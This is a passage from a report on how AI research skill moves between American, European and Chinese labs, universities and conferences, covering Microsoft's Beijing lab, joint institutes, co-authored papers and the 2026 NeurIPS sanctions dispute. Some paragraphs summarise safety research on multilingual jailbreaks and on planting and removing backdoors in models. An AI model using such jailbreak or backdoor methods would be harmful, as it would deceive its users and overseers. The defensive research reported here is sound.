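Two of the lab's early leaders are among the Chinese scientists who warn of catastrophic risk from AI. Zhang Yaqin, its second head, signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zhang Hongjiang, a founding member, became chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which helped host the 2024 meeting on catastrophic risks. There is little basis for crediting Microsoft with their views, since both left the company years before large language models existed and had studied in the West before they joined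 it. The lab may have introduced them to some of the foreign colleagues they later met in talks, but that is a guess.

### What Microsoft barred

In 2018 the lab also co-wrote three papers with people linked to the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric surveillance raises ethics concerns for China-U.S. AI industry sharing*, which cites the Financial Times. One of the papers showed how to work out the lighting of a scene from the highlights on a person's face. Film-makers and augmented-reality programmers need this to insert objects that look real, but critics saw a use in surveillance. Senator Marco Rubio accused Microsoft of complicity in human rights abuses.

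The university had been on the Entity List since 2015. The papers were still legal because they were published, and the military could have read them anyway. The stronger objection is that a joint project also teaches the partner to do the next one alone.

Microsoft researchers in Redmond compiled MS-Celeb-1M, a database of faces, and put it online for anyone to download. Megvii reportedly used it to train its facial-recognition software, according to The Dispatch's *Microsoft, China, and the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Critics also cite this case against Microsoft's Beijing lab, but shutting the lab would not have kept the database from Megvii. Microsoft withdrew the database in 2019.

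By 2023 Microsoft had rules that went beyond what the law required, which its president described in written answers to the US Senate (Smith, 2023). The lab did no joint research with staff or students of Chinese military institutes and gave them no internships or grants. It didn't partner with academics at Chinese universities on the Entity List or the Unverified List, which covers organisations whose use of American goods US officials could not check. It also avoided collaborations in China on sensitive uses such as facial recognition and synthetic media (fake or AI-made images, video and sound).

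Microsoft also kept its lab in China away from the newest work of its partner OpenAI. *Microsoft Debates What to Do With A.I. Lab in China* reports that small teams at Microsoft had early access to GPT-4, and that researchers in China could not join them, according to people with knowledge of the matter. American officials had been asking whether the lab was tenable. They worried that China might hack or infiltrate it, or that its researchers might leave for companies close to the Chinese government.

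These rules were meant to keep sensitive capabilities from reaching China, but they also restrict safety research. The Beijing staff could study ChatGPT after its release, but without early access they could not help test GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before it was released, so they gained no experience of such testing.

The ban on synthetic media has a similar drawback. In 2019 a team from the lab and Peking University built FaceShifter, a program that swaps one person's face for another's. Most of the same people then wrote *Face X-ray for More General Face Forgery Detection* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2019), which describes a way to detect such fakes. A swapped face has to be blended into the original picture, and the detector looks for the seam. For each pixel, it learns to estimate 4M(1 − M), where M is the share of the pixel that comes from the pasted face. This value is zero where the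 pixel comes entirely from one picture and one where the two mix equally. The detector can learn this from blended pairs of genuine photographs, without examples from any face-swapping program, so it also works on fakes made by methods it was not trained on. The team's experience in making fakes very likely helped it to detect them. Microsoft's rule, as Smith worded it, would appear to block both projects.

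The rule on universities unintentionally restricts safety work. In May 2024 the Commerce Department put USTC on the Entity List over its quantum research. If Microsoft still applies the policy Smith described, the Beijing lab could no longer work with USTC's Guangzhong Sun on protecting chatbots from hidden instructions. That work had nothing to do with quantum physics, and the team published all of it.

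### Who moved and who stayed

Microsoft responded to much of this by opening a branch in Vancouver. Researchers there, including those who came from Beijing, can use OpenAI's systems and as much computing power as they need. Moving to Canada can therefore give a researcher access to the latest models without any change in nationality or training, so Microsoft was evidently more worried about where the work took place than about who did it. The branch has not become a center for safety research. Microsoft Research (2023) lists three priorities for it, all of them about AI and cloud infrastructure.

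The first moves of researchers out of China were small, with up to 40 people involved in 2023, according to The Logic's *Microsoft plans to relocate AI researchers from Beijing to Vancouver*, which cited the Financial Times. TechNode's *Microsoft to move top AI experts from China to lab in Canada* (2023) noted that Microsoft disputed the report and said the Vancouver branch would recruit from its labs around the world, including those in China.

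The offers of May 2024 went to many more people, mostly from a different group. Semafor's *Microsoft’s offer to relocate China workers could hit Beijing’s AI ambitions* reports that Microsoft invited 700 to 800 people to move to countries such as the United States, Ireland and Australia, and that most were Chinese engineers in cloud computing and machine learning. South China Morning Post's *Microsoft asks China-based AI workers to move overseas* reports that the company told a Chinese state newspaper that those who stayed could keep their current positions. A month later Smith appeared to contradict this when he told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the invited workers would have to leave China to keep their jobs.

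Two people familiar with the matter later gave Reuters a higher total for 2024, saying that 1,000 top engineers had received offers to leave China and only about a third had accepted. Microsoft confirmed that it had made offers but gave no numbers. If the Reuters figures are right, about 330 people left and 670 declined, which is consistent with some employees' estimate in 2024 that fewer than half would go. Rather than leave, many senior engineers joined Chinese universities and technology companies, where they could do top-level research and stay close to their families.

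So a policy meant to reduce the risk of China gaining Microsoft's expertise probably gave some of it to Chinese employers sooner. How much sooner is uncertain, because people were leaving anyway. In the mid-2010s Microsoft lost about 17 percent of its staff in China each year, and it later cut that to below 10 percent, The Standard reports. At 17 percent a year, half of any group of recruits leaves within four years. At 10 percent it takes six or seven, so a foreign lab that keeps staff longer slows the spread of tacit skill but can't stop it.

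None of these counts separates safety researchers from the rest, so the only evidence about them comes from individual careers. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023), the Beijing lab's survey of what developers should align models to, had five authors, two of whom had left the lab by early 2025. Xiting Wang went to Renmin University in Beijing, and Jindong Wang went to William & Mary, a university in Virginia. Two people are too few to show a pattern, but their moves show that alignment skill went from the lab to both Chinese and American universities.

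Microsoft has pulled back across China. According to the Reuters report, at least 15 of its branch offices and joint ventures closed in five years. The company considered leaving the country in 2023, when some executives thought the political risk outweighed the return. It also considered shutting the Beijing lab, though Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, said in January 2024 that there had been "no discussion or advocacy" to close it. Microsoft stayed because it had a profitable business helping Chinese companies such as ByteDance operate abroad, and because it still wanted Chinese engineers. In June 2026 it cut a further 200 to 400 jobs in its cloud division and offered some of those staff a move to Canada (Feng, 2026, *Microsoft cuts hundreds of mainland cloud jobs*). The research lab remains open, with sites in Beijing, Shanghai, Hong Kong, Tokyo, Singapore and Vancouver.

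### Other American laboratories in China

Microsoft's Beijing research lab has outlasted those of its American competitors. IBM opened a research lab in the city in 1995, three years before Microsoft did, and closed it around the start of 2021. IBM then closed its development labs in China in 2024.

| Laboratory | Opened | Closed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI China Center, Beijing | December 2017 | Wound down after 2018; date unclear | None well documented |
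| IBM's development and systems labs, several cities | From 1999 | August 2024, with more than 1,000 jobs affected | IBM told staff it was moving the work to other countries |
| Microsoft IoT & AI Insider Lab, Shanghai | 2019 | January or February 2025 | None at the time |
| Amazon Web Services AI lab, Shanghai | 2018 | July 2025 | Amazon cited wider job cuts; a scientist at the lab cited US–China tensions |

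Companies seldom gave security as the official reason for closing their labs in China. IBM's sales there had fallen by almost a fifth in 2023, and Amazon was cutting jobs elsewhere too. For *Microsoft shutters AI lab in Shanghai*, Chen had to ask people who worked nearby when Microsoft's lab had shut. That lab helped other companies build products with AI and internet-connected devices, and did not do basic research.

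Google's centre faced the most political pressure. It opened under Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor then also a chief scientist at Google Cloud, who left the company the next year. In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, the highest-ranking US military officer, told senators that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. Google denied working with it, but the company's plans for the centre faded.

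We can learn little about AI safety from these closures, because none of the labs was known for it. Amazon's Shanghai team was best known for the Deep Graph Library, free software for training neural networks on linked data such as customers and their purchases. The code is still online, but the closure broke up the group that knew how to improve it, and its members were free to take jobs with Amazon's Chinese competitors.

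### Chinese laboratories abroad

Chinese companies opened labs in America partly to hire people who would not move to China. In 2014 Baidu, China's largest search company, hired Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google's deep-learning team, as its chief scientist. It promised $300 million over five years for its Silicon Valley AI Lab in Sunnyvale, California.

Ng's recruits included Dario Amodei, who spent about a year there and later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei and several dozen colleagues worked on *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015), which used one design to recognise speech in both English and Mandarin. Amodei has since said that he first noticed in those experiments how steadily models improved with more data and computing power.

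Another team at the lab measured the effect. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) found that a model's error falls as a power of the amount of training data. The error is roughly a × m^b, where m is the amount of data, a is a constant, and b was between −0.07 and −0.35 for the tasks tested. Each doubling of the data therefore cuts the error by about 5 to 22 percent. Rules of this kind later led American companies to spend billions of dollars on larger models. Baidu had funded and published an early version, but its American competitors made more use of it than Baidu did.

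Amodei began publishing on safety after moving from Baidu to Google. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed practical ways in which AI systems might do unintended harm. Greg Diamos, an author of the scaling paper, helped start the benchmark project that grew into MLCommons, which later built the AILuminate safety test. Diamos also co-founded the American AI company Lamini, and Ng founded Landing AI. These researchers left Baidu with general experience in building and measuring large systems. Some of that experience later helped safety work, just as the Beijing lab's alumni used their general skills in surveillance.

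Chinese companies' more recent research abroad includes work on safety. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), from Alibaba's DAMO Academy in Singapore and Nanyang Technological University, tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 315 harmful English requests translated into nine other languages. The models were about three times as likely to give a harmful answer in languages with little online text, such as Bengali and Swahili, as in widely used ones. When the researchers combined the translated requests with a deliberate jailbreak, 81 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 41 percent of GPT-4's were unsafe. Further safety training on model-generated examples in several languages reduced the problem. The lab's location helps explain the topic, since Alibaba was then building models for South-East Asia and OpenAI's safety training had concentrated on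 English.

ByteDance's research group in California produced *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023). Ordinary training adjusts a model to make a given answer more likely. The method reverses that process on examples of harmful answers, while keeping the model's replies to normal questions close to what they were. In the paper's tests, this made models less harmful than RLHF did, in 2 percent of the computing time. It needs only examples of bad behaviour, which are easier to collect than carefully written good ones, but it is less useful for teaching a model what to say instead. ByteDance and any competitor that read the paper could use the method in their own products.

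American controls have also shrunk some Chinese labs. Two months after the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, the company cut more than 600 of the roughly 850 jobs at Futurewei, its American research arm. Huawei blamed the listing. It kept its research centres in Europe, including those in Munich and Paris.

Singapore has gained from the pressure on both sides. Microsoft Research Asia and Alibaba now both have labs there, so a safety researcher can move from an American employer to a Chinese one without leaving the city.

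## What do university partnerships and joint institutes carry?

University partnerships mainly carry research training. Unlike company laboratories, which train their own employees, joint institutes train students who will soon leave to work for somebody else. Little of the documented joint work concerns AI safety, and the clearest examples come from researchers who chose to write papers together rather than from the big institutes.

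### How a joint institute works

A joint institute is a school or laboratory that two universities run together. *CCP on the Quad* (2024), a report from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, is the most detailed public account of Chinese–American joint institutes. Republican staff of two House committees wrote it after obtaining documents from Berkeley and Georgia Tech. They wanted universities to leave these institutes and chose examples that supported their case, but their figures on money and boards come from the documents.

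The staff counted 21 joint institutes that concentrated on science and engineering. American professors often spend at least eight weeks a year at an institute, about 15 percent of their time, while keeping their posts and grants at home. They teach, supervise graduate students, do research and advise local companies. Under Chinese law, each institute's board must have a Chinese majority, and its students are meant to be mainly Chinese citizens.

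The Chinese side usually pays most of the cost of a partnership or joint institute, including equipment, which for AI research is largely computing power. The Tsinghua-Berkeley Shenzhen Institute sought contracts in 2017, 2019 and 2020 with a supercomputing centre in Guangzhou that had been on a US blacklist since 2015.

Much of what students gain at a joint institute is tacit skill, which they pick up by watching a supervisor work. A doctoral student with a supervisor in each country can also carry habits from one group to the other.

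The sociologist Harry Collins studied this kind of learning in the early 1970s, when British laboratories were trying to copy a new gas laser from Canada. None got one working from written instructions alone, and everyone who succeeded had talked to people who had already built one. AI should be easier to copy because researchers can share code as well as papers, but the long effort to reproduce OpenAI's RLHF results suggests that even code leaves out some of what people need to know.

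### From Berkeley to Shenzhen and back

In September 2014, the heads of Tsinghua University and the University of California, Berkeley, and the mayor of Shenzhen signed an agreement to set up a joint institute (Tsinghua University, *Tsinghua and UC Berkeley launch research and graduate education partnership*). The partners planned research and graduate teaching on both campuses, starting with nanotechnology, low-carbon energy and data science (Lab Manager, *UC Berkeley and Tsinghua University Launch Research and Graduate Education Partnership*). Berkeley's governing board approved the university's part in July 2015, before the University of California's *Delegation of Authority* (2015) formally delegated powers. By 2019 the institute had 18 laboratories (China Daily, *Tsinghua-Berkeley Shenzhen Institute*).

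Shenzhen committed $52 million to the joint institute in 2014 and had raised this to at least $220 million by 2018. Tsinghua added $19 million. Four of the eleven board members came from Berkeley, four from Tsinghua and three from the city government, so Tsinghua and the city could together outvote Berkeley.

Dozens of Berkeley professors worked there. One of them, David Patterson, a winner of computing's Turing Award, led a laboratory on RISC-V, a chip design standard that anyone can use for free. Engineers in Shenzhen could have downloaded the standard without his laboratory, but the laboratory could also give them practice designing chips with experts.

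The House committee began investigating the institute in mid-2023. The committee's chairman complained early on, in *Video About UC Berkeley Collaborating with CCP* (2023), that the institute worked with military-linked universities, included blacklisted companies on its advisory board and supported research that China could use for military or intelligence purposes.

In the 2024 report, the staff found 317 publications that people at the institute had written with the "Seven Sons of National Defense", seven universities with deep ties to the arms industry (the staff may have counted a paper twice if it involved two of the seven). One publication was about detecting targets in infrared images. Researchers on another project, about underwater communication by light, themselves mentioned passing information between submarines and ships. A subsidiary of Tongfang, a supplier to the Chinese military,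 signed a $19 million research agreement that gave it first claim on the resulting inventions.

These are good reasons to worry about the institute, but weaker evidence of what Berkeley contributed. Most of the 317 papers could have come from Tsinghua's staff and students without help from Berkeley. The Select Committee also found that 14 Berkeley professors had worked on federal grants worth more than $18.5 million while teaching in Shenzhen. That money paid for research in the United States, and we can't tell from the total how much of the resulting skill the professors passed on.

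Two of the committee's cases involve Berkeley faculty more directly. A professor of AI with Pentagon funding did research with the Chinese company Tencent and with CloudMinds, which the US government later blacklisted. Another faculty member, with $1.2 million from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, worked on fast insect-sized robots with people at Chinese defence universities. In both cases an American expert worked with the people the committee was worried about, so tacit skill could have passed between them.

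Berkeley disputed many of the findings, according to *U.S. Research Aided Chinese Military Technology, House Republicans Say*. Its vice chancellor for research, Katherine Yelick, said that Berkeley's researchers only did work that they published openly, and that she knew of no Berkeley faculty doing any other kind of work at the institute. Her response addresses the charge of leaking secrets but not the one about training.

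By September 2024, Berkeley had told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that it was giving up its ownership of the joint institute with Tsinghua. The committee's *Universities Step Up, End China Ties* (2025) lists Berkeley among the universities that ended their partnerships. Berkeley could withdraw its name and stop sending professors, but it couldn't take back what the students had learned. Tsinghua had already built a larger graduate school in Shenzhen, based partly on the institute and with some of the same professors.

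### Georgia Tech, Michigan and the Pentagon's audit

Georgia Tech's partnership with Tianjin University focused more on teaching. It began as a summer programme in 2009, expanded into a joint graduate programme in electrical and computer engineering in 2014, and then became the Georgia Tech Shenzhen Institute. The House staff mainly objected that professors taught subjects there, such as signal processing, that they also researched for the US military. Nine of these professors had together managed more than 140 federal grants, at least 65 of which were active while they taught in Shenzhen.

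Georgia Tech called the claims unsubstantiated and said that the institute had done no research, transferred no technology and sent no federal money to China, according to ABC News' *US-China research has given Beijing's military technology a boost, House GOP says*. If so, the students mostly learned what engineers learn in any good master's programme. But Georgia Tech's denial covered only the Shenzhen institute, and its wider partnership with Tianjin did include research. A physicist who worked at both universities helped to make the first functional semiconductor from graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick. According to the resulting 2024 paper, Tianjin's laboratory did most of the work.

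The Commerce Department put Tianjin University on the Entity List in 2020. Reuters' *Georgia Tech to end China partnerships following concerns over military ties* reports that Georgia Tech waited almost four years for Tianjin to get off the list, then decided the partnership was "no longer tenable". About 300 students were in the programme at the time.

The University of Michigan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University opened their joint institute in 2006. Many of its undergraduates spent two years in Shanghai and two in Ann Arbor and earned a degree from each university. In October 2024, US prosecutors accused five of these students of lying about a night-time visit to a Michigan military site where Taiwanese troops were training. None of the charges concerned anything the students had learned in class. John Moolenaar, who by then chaired the House committee, urged Michigan to leave the institute,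 citing the case and joint research that he thought could help China's military. Michigan announced in January 2025 that it would end the partnership, and its president said the university had to balance its international work against national security. Shanghai Jiao Tong kept the institute open under a new name.

MIT left Russia much faster. It had helped found Skoltech, a graduate university near Moscow, in 2011, and ended the partnership on 25 February 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. MIT left in protest at the Russian government's actions, whereas Berkeley and Georgia Tech left after years of argument about their partners' links to the military.

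In August 2026 the Pentagon widened its scrutiny from a few well-known institutes to university partnerships in general. It gave 30 universities two weeks to review their ties with the 130 institutions on its risk list and end any it would consider problematic, or risk losing funding. Hollingsworth (2026), in *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions*, quotes Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents. She objected that the order implied wrongdoing without evidence, and said most of the council's members had moved away from such partnerships after the first version of the list.

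The Pentagon announced in October that the universities had taken more than 80 "termination-related" actions. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called the programmes "propaganda cells" that were out to steal intellectual property. But *DOD Declares Foreign Partnerships Audit a Success* (Custer, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 17 universities' replies, which found that many had already planned to end the programmes or were doing work that wasn't sensitive. Six of the 17 intended to keep at least some of their Chinese ties. The count of 80 is therefore weak evidence of how much knowledge the Pentagon stopped from leaving.

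Virginia Tech is one of the universities that had already decided to close a joint programme. It stopped admitting students to its joint undergraduate programme with Xidian University in 2025 and was letting those already enrolled finish by 2029. It now plans to end the programme after this academic year, according to IANS's *US university fast-tracks closure of joint programme with Chinese institution* (2026). Moolenaar wants to go further, with a law that would deny Pentagon research money to any university with a joint institute in China, as he announced in *In New Report, Moolenaar and Walberg Identify More University Partnerships* (2025).

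### Europe's joint papers

Most academic cooperation happens without a joint institute. MERICS's *AI entanglements* collected 36,951 English-language AI papers from 2017 to 2022 that had at least one author at an institution in mainland China or Hong Kong and one at an institution in Europe. Most involved no formal partnership between universities.

British institutions contributed to about 47 percent of the papers and German ones to about 12 percent. The share of Britain's AI papers with a Chinese co-author rose from 11 percent in 2017 to 21 percent in 2021. Papers with British co-authors made up only about 3 percent of China's English-language output over the same years, so Britain had more to lose from a break in collaboration, at least by this measure.

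To look for military and surveillance uses, the MERICS team first identified 16,386 papers with co-authors at Chinese institutions that the military controlled or had close ties to. These papers made up 44 percent of the total, but they included medical and environmental research. The team then searched for keywords on surveillance, cybersecurity, information operations and other military uses, and checked the results against institutions that were especially risky in each field.

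Some cases are hard to defend. In 2022 a researcher at the German military's university in Munich co-wrote a study with the Chinese military's Information Engineering University on extracting data from satellite and aerial images, a step that automated targeting requires. A year earlier, a researcher at the University of Huddersfield worked on detecting "abnormal" behaviour in surveillance video with a university in Xi'an that ran joint laboratories with China's police ministry.

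Not every joint paper transfers knowledge from Europe to China. About half of the papers disclosed who funded the research, and 80 percent of those had Chinese funding. MERICS also suspects that many of the authors at European universities were Chinese students or postdoctoral researchers. Some of these papers may simply be the work of a young researcher in London or Munich and a former professor in China.

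The balance of skill between partners can also change, as it did at LIAMA. French and Chinese research institutes founded this joint laboratory in 1997 to help China develop its AI research, and at its peak it connected 18 laboratories. The Chinese partner, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, became a leading AI centre and also worked with the police on face and iris recognition. LIAMA's last reported activities were in 2019.

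Newer counts cover Britain but are not specific to AI. Strider's *Chinese Government Exploiting UK Universities to Advance Military Technology* (2025) reports more than 8,000 joint publications and collaborations with military-linked Chinese institutions since 2020. Nearly 400 were papers with one military university under US sanctions. Strider sells research-security services, so it has an interest in finding a large problem. CEIAS's *United Kingdom opaque research ties hidden CCP influence* counts at least 80 formal partnerships in science and engineering with Chinese universities that were on export-restriction lists or had links to espionage or cyberattacks.

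### From co-authorship to harm

*Shared Labs, Shared Harm*, a December 2025 report by the consultancy Strategy Risks, makes the most serious accusation against joint AI papers, that they help the Chinese state abuse human rights. The Human Rights Foundation, a New York campaign group, paid for the report, which covers two state-backed institutions, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI). The two published about 11,000 papers between 2020 and August 2025, some 3,000 of them with overseas co-authors, according to NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* (2025).

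The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) examines two laboratories, including SAIRI, and its evidence about who the partners are is solid. SAIRI's director came from the state company CETC, which built a policing system that the authorities used for mass detention in Xinjiang. SAIRI also works with the police ministry and with the surveillance companies iFlytek and SenseTime. Researchers at MIT, Stanford, Oxford and other Western universities wrote papers with the two laboratories, sometimes on subjects such as tracking people in video. Western taxpayers paid for some of this work. For SAIRI, the report lists 17 acknowledgements of American federal funding, 13 of them for funding from the National Science Foundation.

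The evidence linking these papers to abuse is thin. Showing that a collaboration did harm would require evidence that the police used the method, that the Western authors supplied something the Chinese authors lacked, and that the police couldn't have got it by reading the paper. The published findings establish none of these for any particular paper. The Chinese side is unlikely to have lacked money, since Zhejiang Lab received $1.25 billion from its provincial government between 2021 and 2023.

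The argument about surveillance can be taken too far, as it is with AlphaTracker, a program neuroscientists use to follow several similar-looking mice in one cage. The Human Rights Foundation describes it as a system for identifying and continuously monitoring "individuals in crowded or obscured settings". Its developers adapted it from AlphaPose, a program for tracking human bodies built by a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The surveillance-related skill was therefore in China first, and the collaboration turned it into a tool for American brain research.

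A British case is more troubling. Public funders gave $13 million to a motion-analysis programme at the University of Bath that formally listed Zhejiang Lab as a partner. The programme's work included recognising people by their gait, which Chinese police do when they can't see a face. A partnership on that subject could well pass on useful skills, although one would still need to find out what the people in Bath taught their partners.

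Strategy Risks partly anticipates this objection. In a passage that NTD quotes, it says the risk comes from the laboratories' ties to the security services, "not from the scientific framing of the projects themselves". That is a reasonable ground for refusing to work with an institution at all, since its staff may use whatever they learn for other purposes. But this reasoning applies to every subject, so a joint paper on making AI safer would be as suspect as one on gait recognition.

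### Safety work inside these ties

The best-known joint paper on safety is probably *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023). Researchers at Peking University led it, with co-authors at Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Southern California and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. It divides the field into "forward" alignment, which means training a system to do what people intend, and "backward" alignment, which means checking whether the training worked and governing the system accordingly. A survey mostly passes on explicit knowledge, but to write this one the collaborators had to agree on what the field's problems were and which results to believe. Chinese and Western safety researchers seldom discuss those questions with each other at such length.

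Yaodong Yang, who leads the Peking group, took his doctorate at University College London and taught at King's College London before he moved to Beijing. British universities helped train the head of one of China's main alignment groups, though his work in London was mostly on how several AI systems learn to compete or cooperate.

A second paper came from one of the partnerships that worry governments most. *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) describes how to remove a backdoor, a hidden flaw that an attacker plants in a model by tampering with its training data. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small sticker on a road sign, and then gives the answer the attacker wants. The defender first copies the model and trains the copy a little further on clean data, which weakens the copy's backdoor. The defender then trains the original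 model to focus on the same parts of each clean image as the copy does, which removes most of what is left of the backdoor. The method needs only about 5 percent as much data as the original training.

The paper's first author was at Xidian University, and his co-authors included researchers at the University of Illinois and at Melbourne and Deakin universities in Australia. First authors in machine learning have usually done most of the experiments, so the Chinese partner probably supplied much of the labour as well as some of the ideas, though the team didn't publish a breakdown of who did what. The code is public, and developers anywhere can use it.

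MERICS names Xidian, whose programme Virginia Tech is closing early, as a university that supports Chinese defence and intelligence projects with its computer science. The Chinese military has reason to want such a method too, because an army that plans to use AI in weapons needs to know that an enemy can't fool that AI or plant a backdoor in it. At a robotics conference that Georgia Tech's Shenzhen institute hosted in 2019, researchers from a Chinese military university presented work on protecting AI systems from adversarial attacks, which are slight changes to an input that make a model fail.

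Existing counts of joint papers can easily miss safety work. MERICS used cybersecurity as a warning keyword, so a joint paper on protecting a model from theft could have been counted as risky. Nobody seems to have searched the same papers for alignment, testing or safeguards.

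## How much travels through publications, conferences and open-weight models?

China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers and remained so through 2022, the last year with complete data, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Joint authorship is also only a small part of how published work spreads, since a researcher in Shanghai can read a Stanford paper an hour after it goes online, and co-authorship figures don't include that kind of exchange.

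### How many safety papers there are

*AI safety*, a data page from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), has the newest counts of AI safety papers by country. They cover papers in English and include a paper with authors in two countries in both totals.

| Country | Safety papers, 2019–2024 | Growth, 2019–2024 | Share of all safety papers | Share of the most-cited safety papers |
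|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 21% | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 12% | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 5% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 4% | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 4% | 2% |

These numbers depend heavily on what counts as safety. ETO defines it as research on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with "minimal adverse side effects". This includes work on alignment, bias, explaining a model's decisions, and robustness to noisy or hostile inputs. A paper on keeping a tumour detector accurate after a hospital changes its scanners would probably count. Most work on privacy or public policy would not.

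To apply the definition, staff at Georgetown first labelled a sample of papers by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules, many of them based on keywords, and kept those that were right at least 74 percent of the time. It used the rules to give rough labels to more papers, trained a classifier on those labels, and ran it on all the English-language AI papers in its database. The classifier is bound to mislabel some papers, and ETO calls the totals estimates.

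A narrower definition gives much smaller numbers. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, counted only technical work on the safety of the most advanced models and found nearly 15 Chinese papers a month, compared with an average of 94 in ETO's count.

ETO's figures also shift between editions. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* attributes 30 percent of about 45,000 safety papers from 2018 to 2023 to American organisations. That is about 13,500 papers, more than ETO now counts for a later and busier period, so ETO must have changed its data or methods. Comparing countries within one edition is safer than following one country across several.

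Both editions put China second. It has 57 percent as many safety papers as the United States, but about twice the share of all AI papers, according to Poleg's *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers*. Chinese researchers therefore seem to put less of their effort into safety, at least in work published in English. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype a new study finds little research* reported that 5 percent of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 were about safety, against 1 percent of Chinese ones. But China's output has grown much faster since then. Tsinghua University now leads all institutions with 145 of the most-cited safety papers, followed by Carnegie Mellon with 126.

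### Papers with authors in both countries

No recent count of joint papers seems to cover the whole safety field. For research on bias in AI, *Whose fairness?* (2026) found 13 papers with both American and Chinese authors. American researchers wrote more with colleagues in Britain (29), Canada (17) and Germany (14), so China may not be their most frequent partner in every branch of safety.

WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* counted joint US-Chinese papers on all AI topics at the NeurIPS conference. It found 134 among 4,497 papers in 2024 (3.0 percent) and 141 among 5,290 in 2025 (2.7 percent). ETO estimates that about 2 percent of AI research is on safety. At that rate, only about three of the 141 joint papers would be on safety. The true figure is probably higher, because safety is a popular subject at NeurIPS, but it can't be large.

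Counts over longer periods conflict. ETO found that joint US–Chinese AI papers rose by about 3 percent from 2020 to 2021, but Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications, told The Wire China that the partnership in AI had peaked in 2019. They used different databases. Most likely, the number of joint papers has stayed fairly steady while the field has kept growing. Researchers' impressions can be gloomier than the counts. Mengye Ren of New York University told The Wire China that there were "very few, if any" collaborations across the two countries, although WIRED found 141 at a conference for which Ren had handled communications.

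China also has fewer alternative partners. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) finds that from 2017 to 2021 the United States had significant links with 46 countries and China with 17, mostly neighbours and allies.

### Five days in March

Unlike a paper, a conference lets people ask a poster's author what went wrong and lets companies recruit staff. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025, and that year China overtook the United States in papers presented, according to The Wire China.

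On 23 March 2026 the NeurIPS Foundation, which is based in California, published the handbook for its next conference. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that, in a new clause, the foundation said it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to anyone representing a sanctioned organisation. For the names of those organisations, it linked to an online tool that *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026) identifies as the US Treasury's Sanctions List Search.

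The tool searches several lists, two of which matter here. Americans must freeze the property of anyone on the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list and generally may not deal with them without a licence. The other list names companies that the Treasury connects with China's military and surveillance industries, and it only bars Americans from trading in their shares and similar securities. Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and the chipmaker SMIC are on this second list, which does not stop Americans from reviewing their papers. But a search for "Huawei" still returned a match, so the clause appeared to shut out a company that had sponsored the conference in earlier years, along with anyone who had written a paper with its staff.

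On Wednesday the China Computer Federation, the country's professional society for computer scientists, told Chinese researchers to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and stop submitting papers to it. According to Huanqiu's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (2026), the federation also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its catalogue of recommended conferences. Chinese universities use the catalogue when they decide on promotions, so removal would hurt researchers who publish there.

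The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a much larger federation of scientific societies, joined in on Thursday, accusing the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). On Friday 27 March, CAST announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it had stopped taking applications to fund attendance at NeurIPS 2026 and that researchers applying for its projects could no longer offer papers from the conference as their representative work. However, it would recognise the influence of a paper that a Chinese scientific society had evaluated.

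NeurIPS backed down the same day. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) said that the linked tool covered "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than the law required it to follow, and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. It changed the link and clarified the text so that the rule covers only the SDN list. That list is broader than The Wire China's description of it as a list of drug traffickers and terrorist groups, and Tang puts the number of Chinese entities on it at about 873. Some Chinese authors may therefore still be excluded, but Huawei's are not.

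The original NeurIPS clause would have had a modest effect on safety research. Huawei employees helped write the Singapore Consensus on safety research priorities, and under the clause NeurIPS would have refused a safety paper by the same people. Export law did not require this, because it exempts published research.

### The IEEE's earlier retreat

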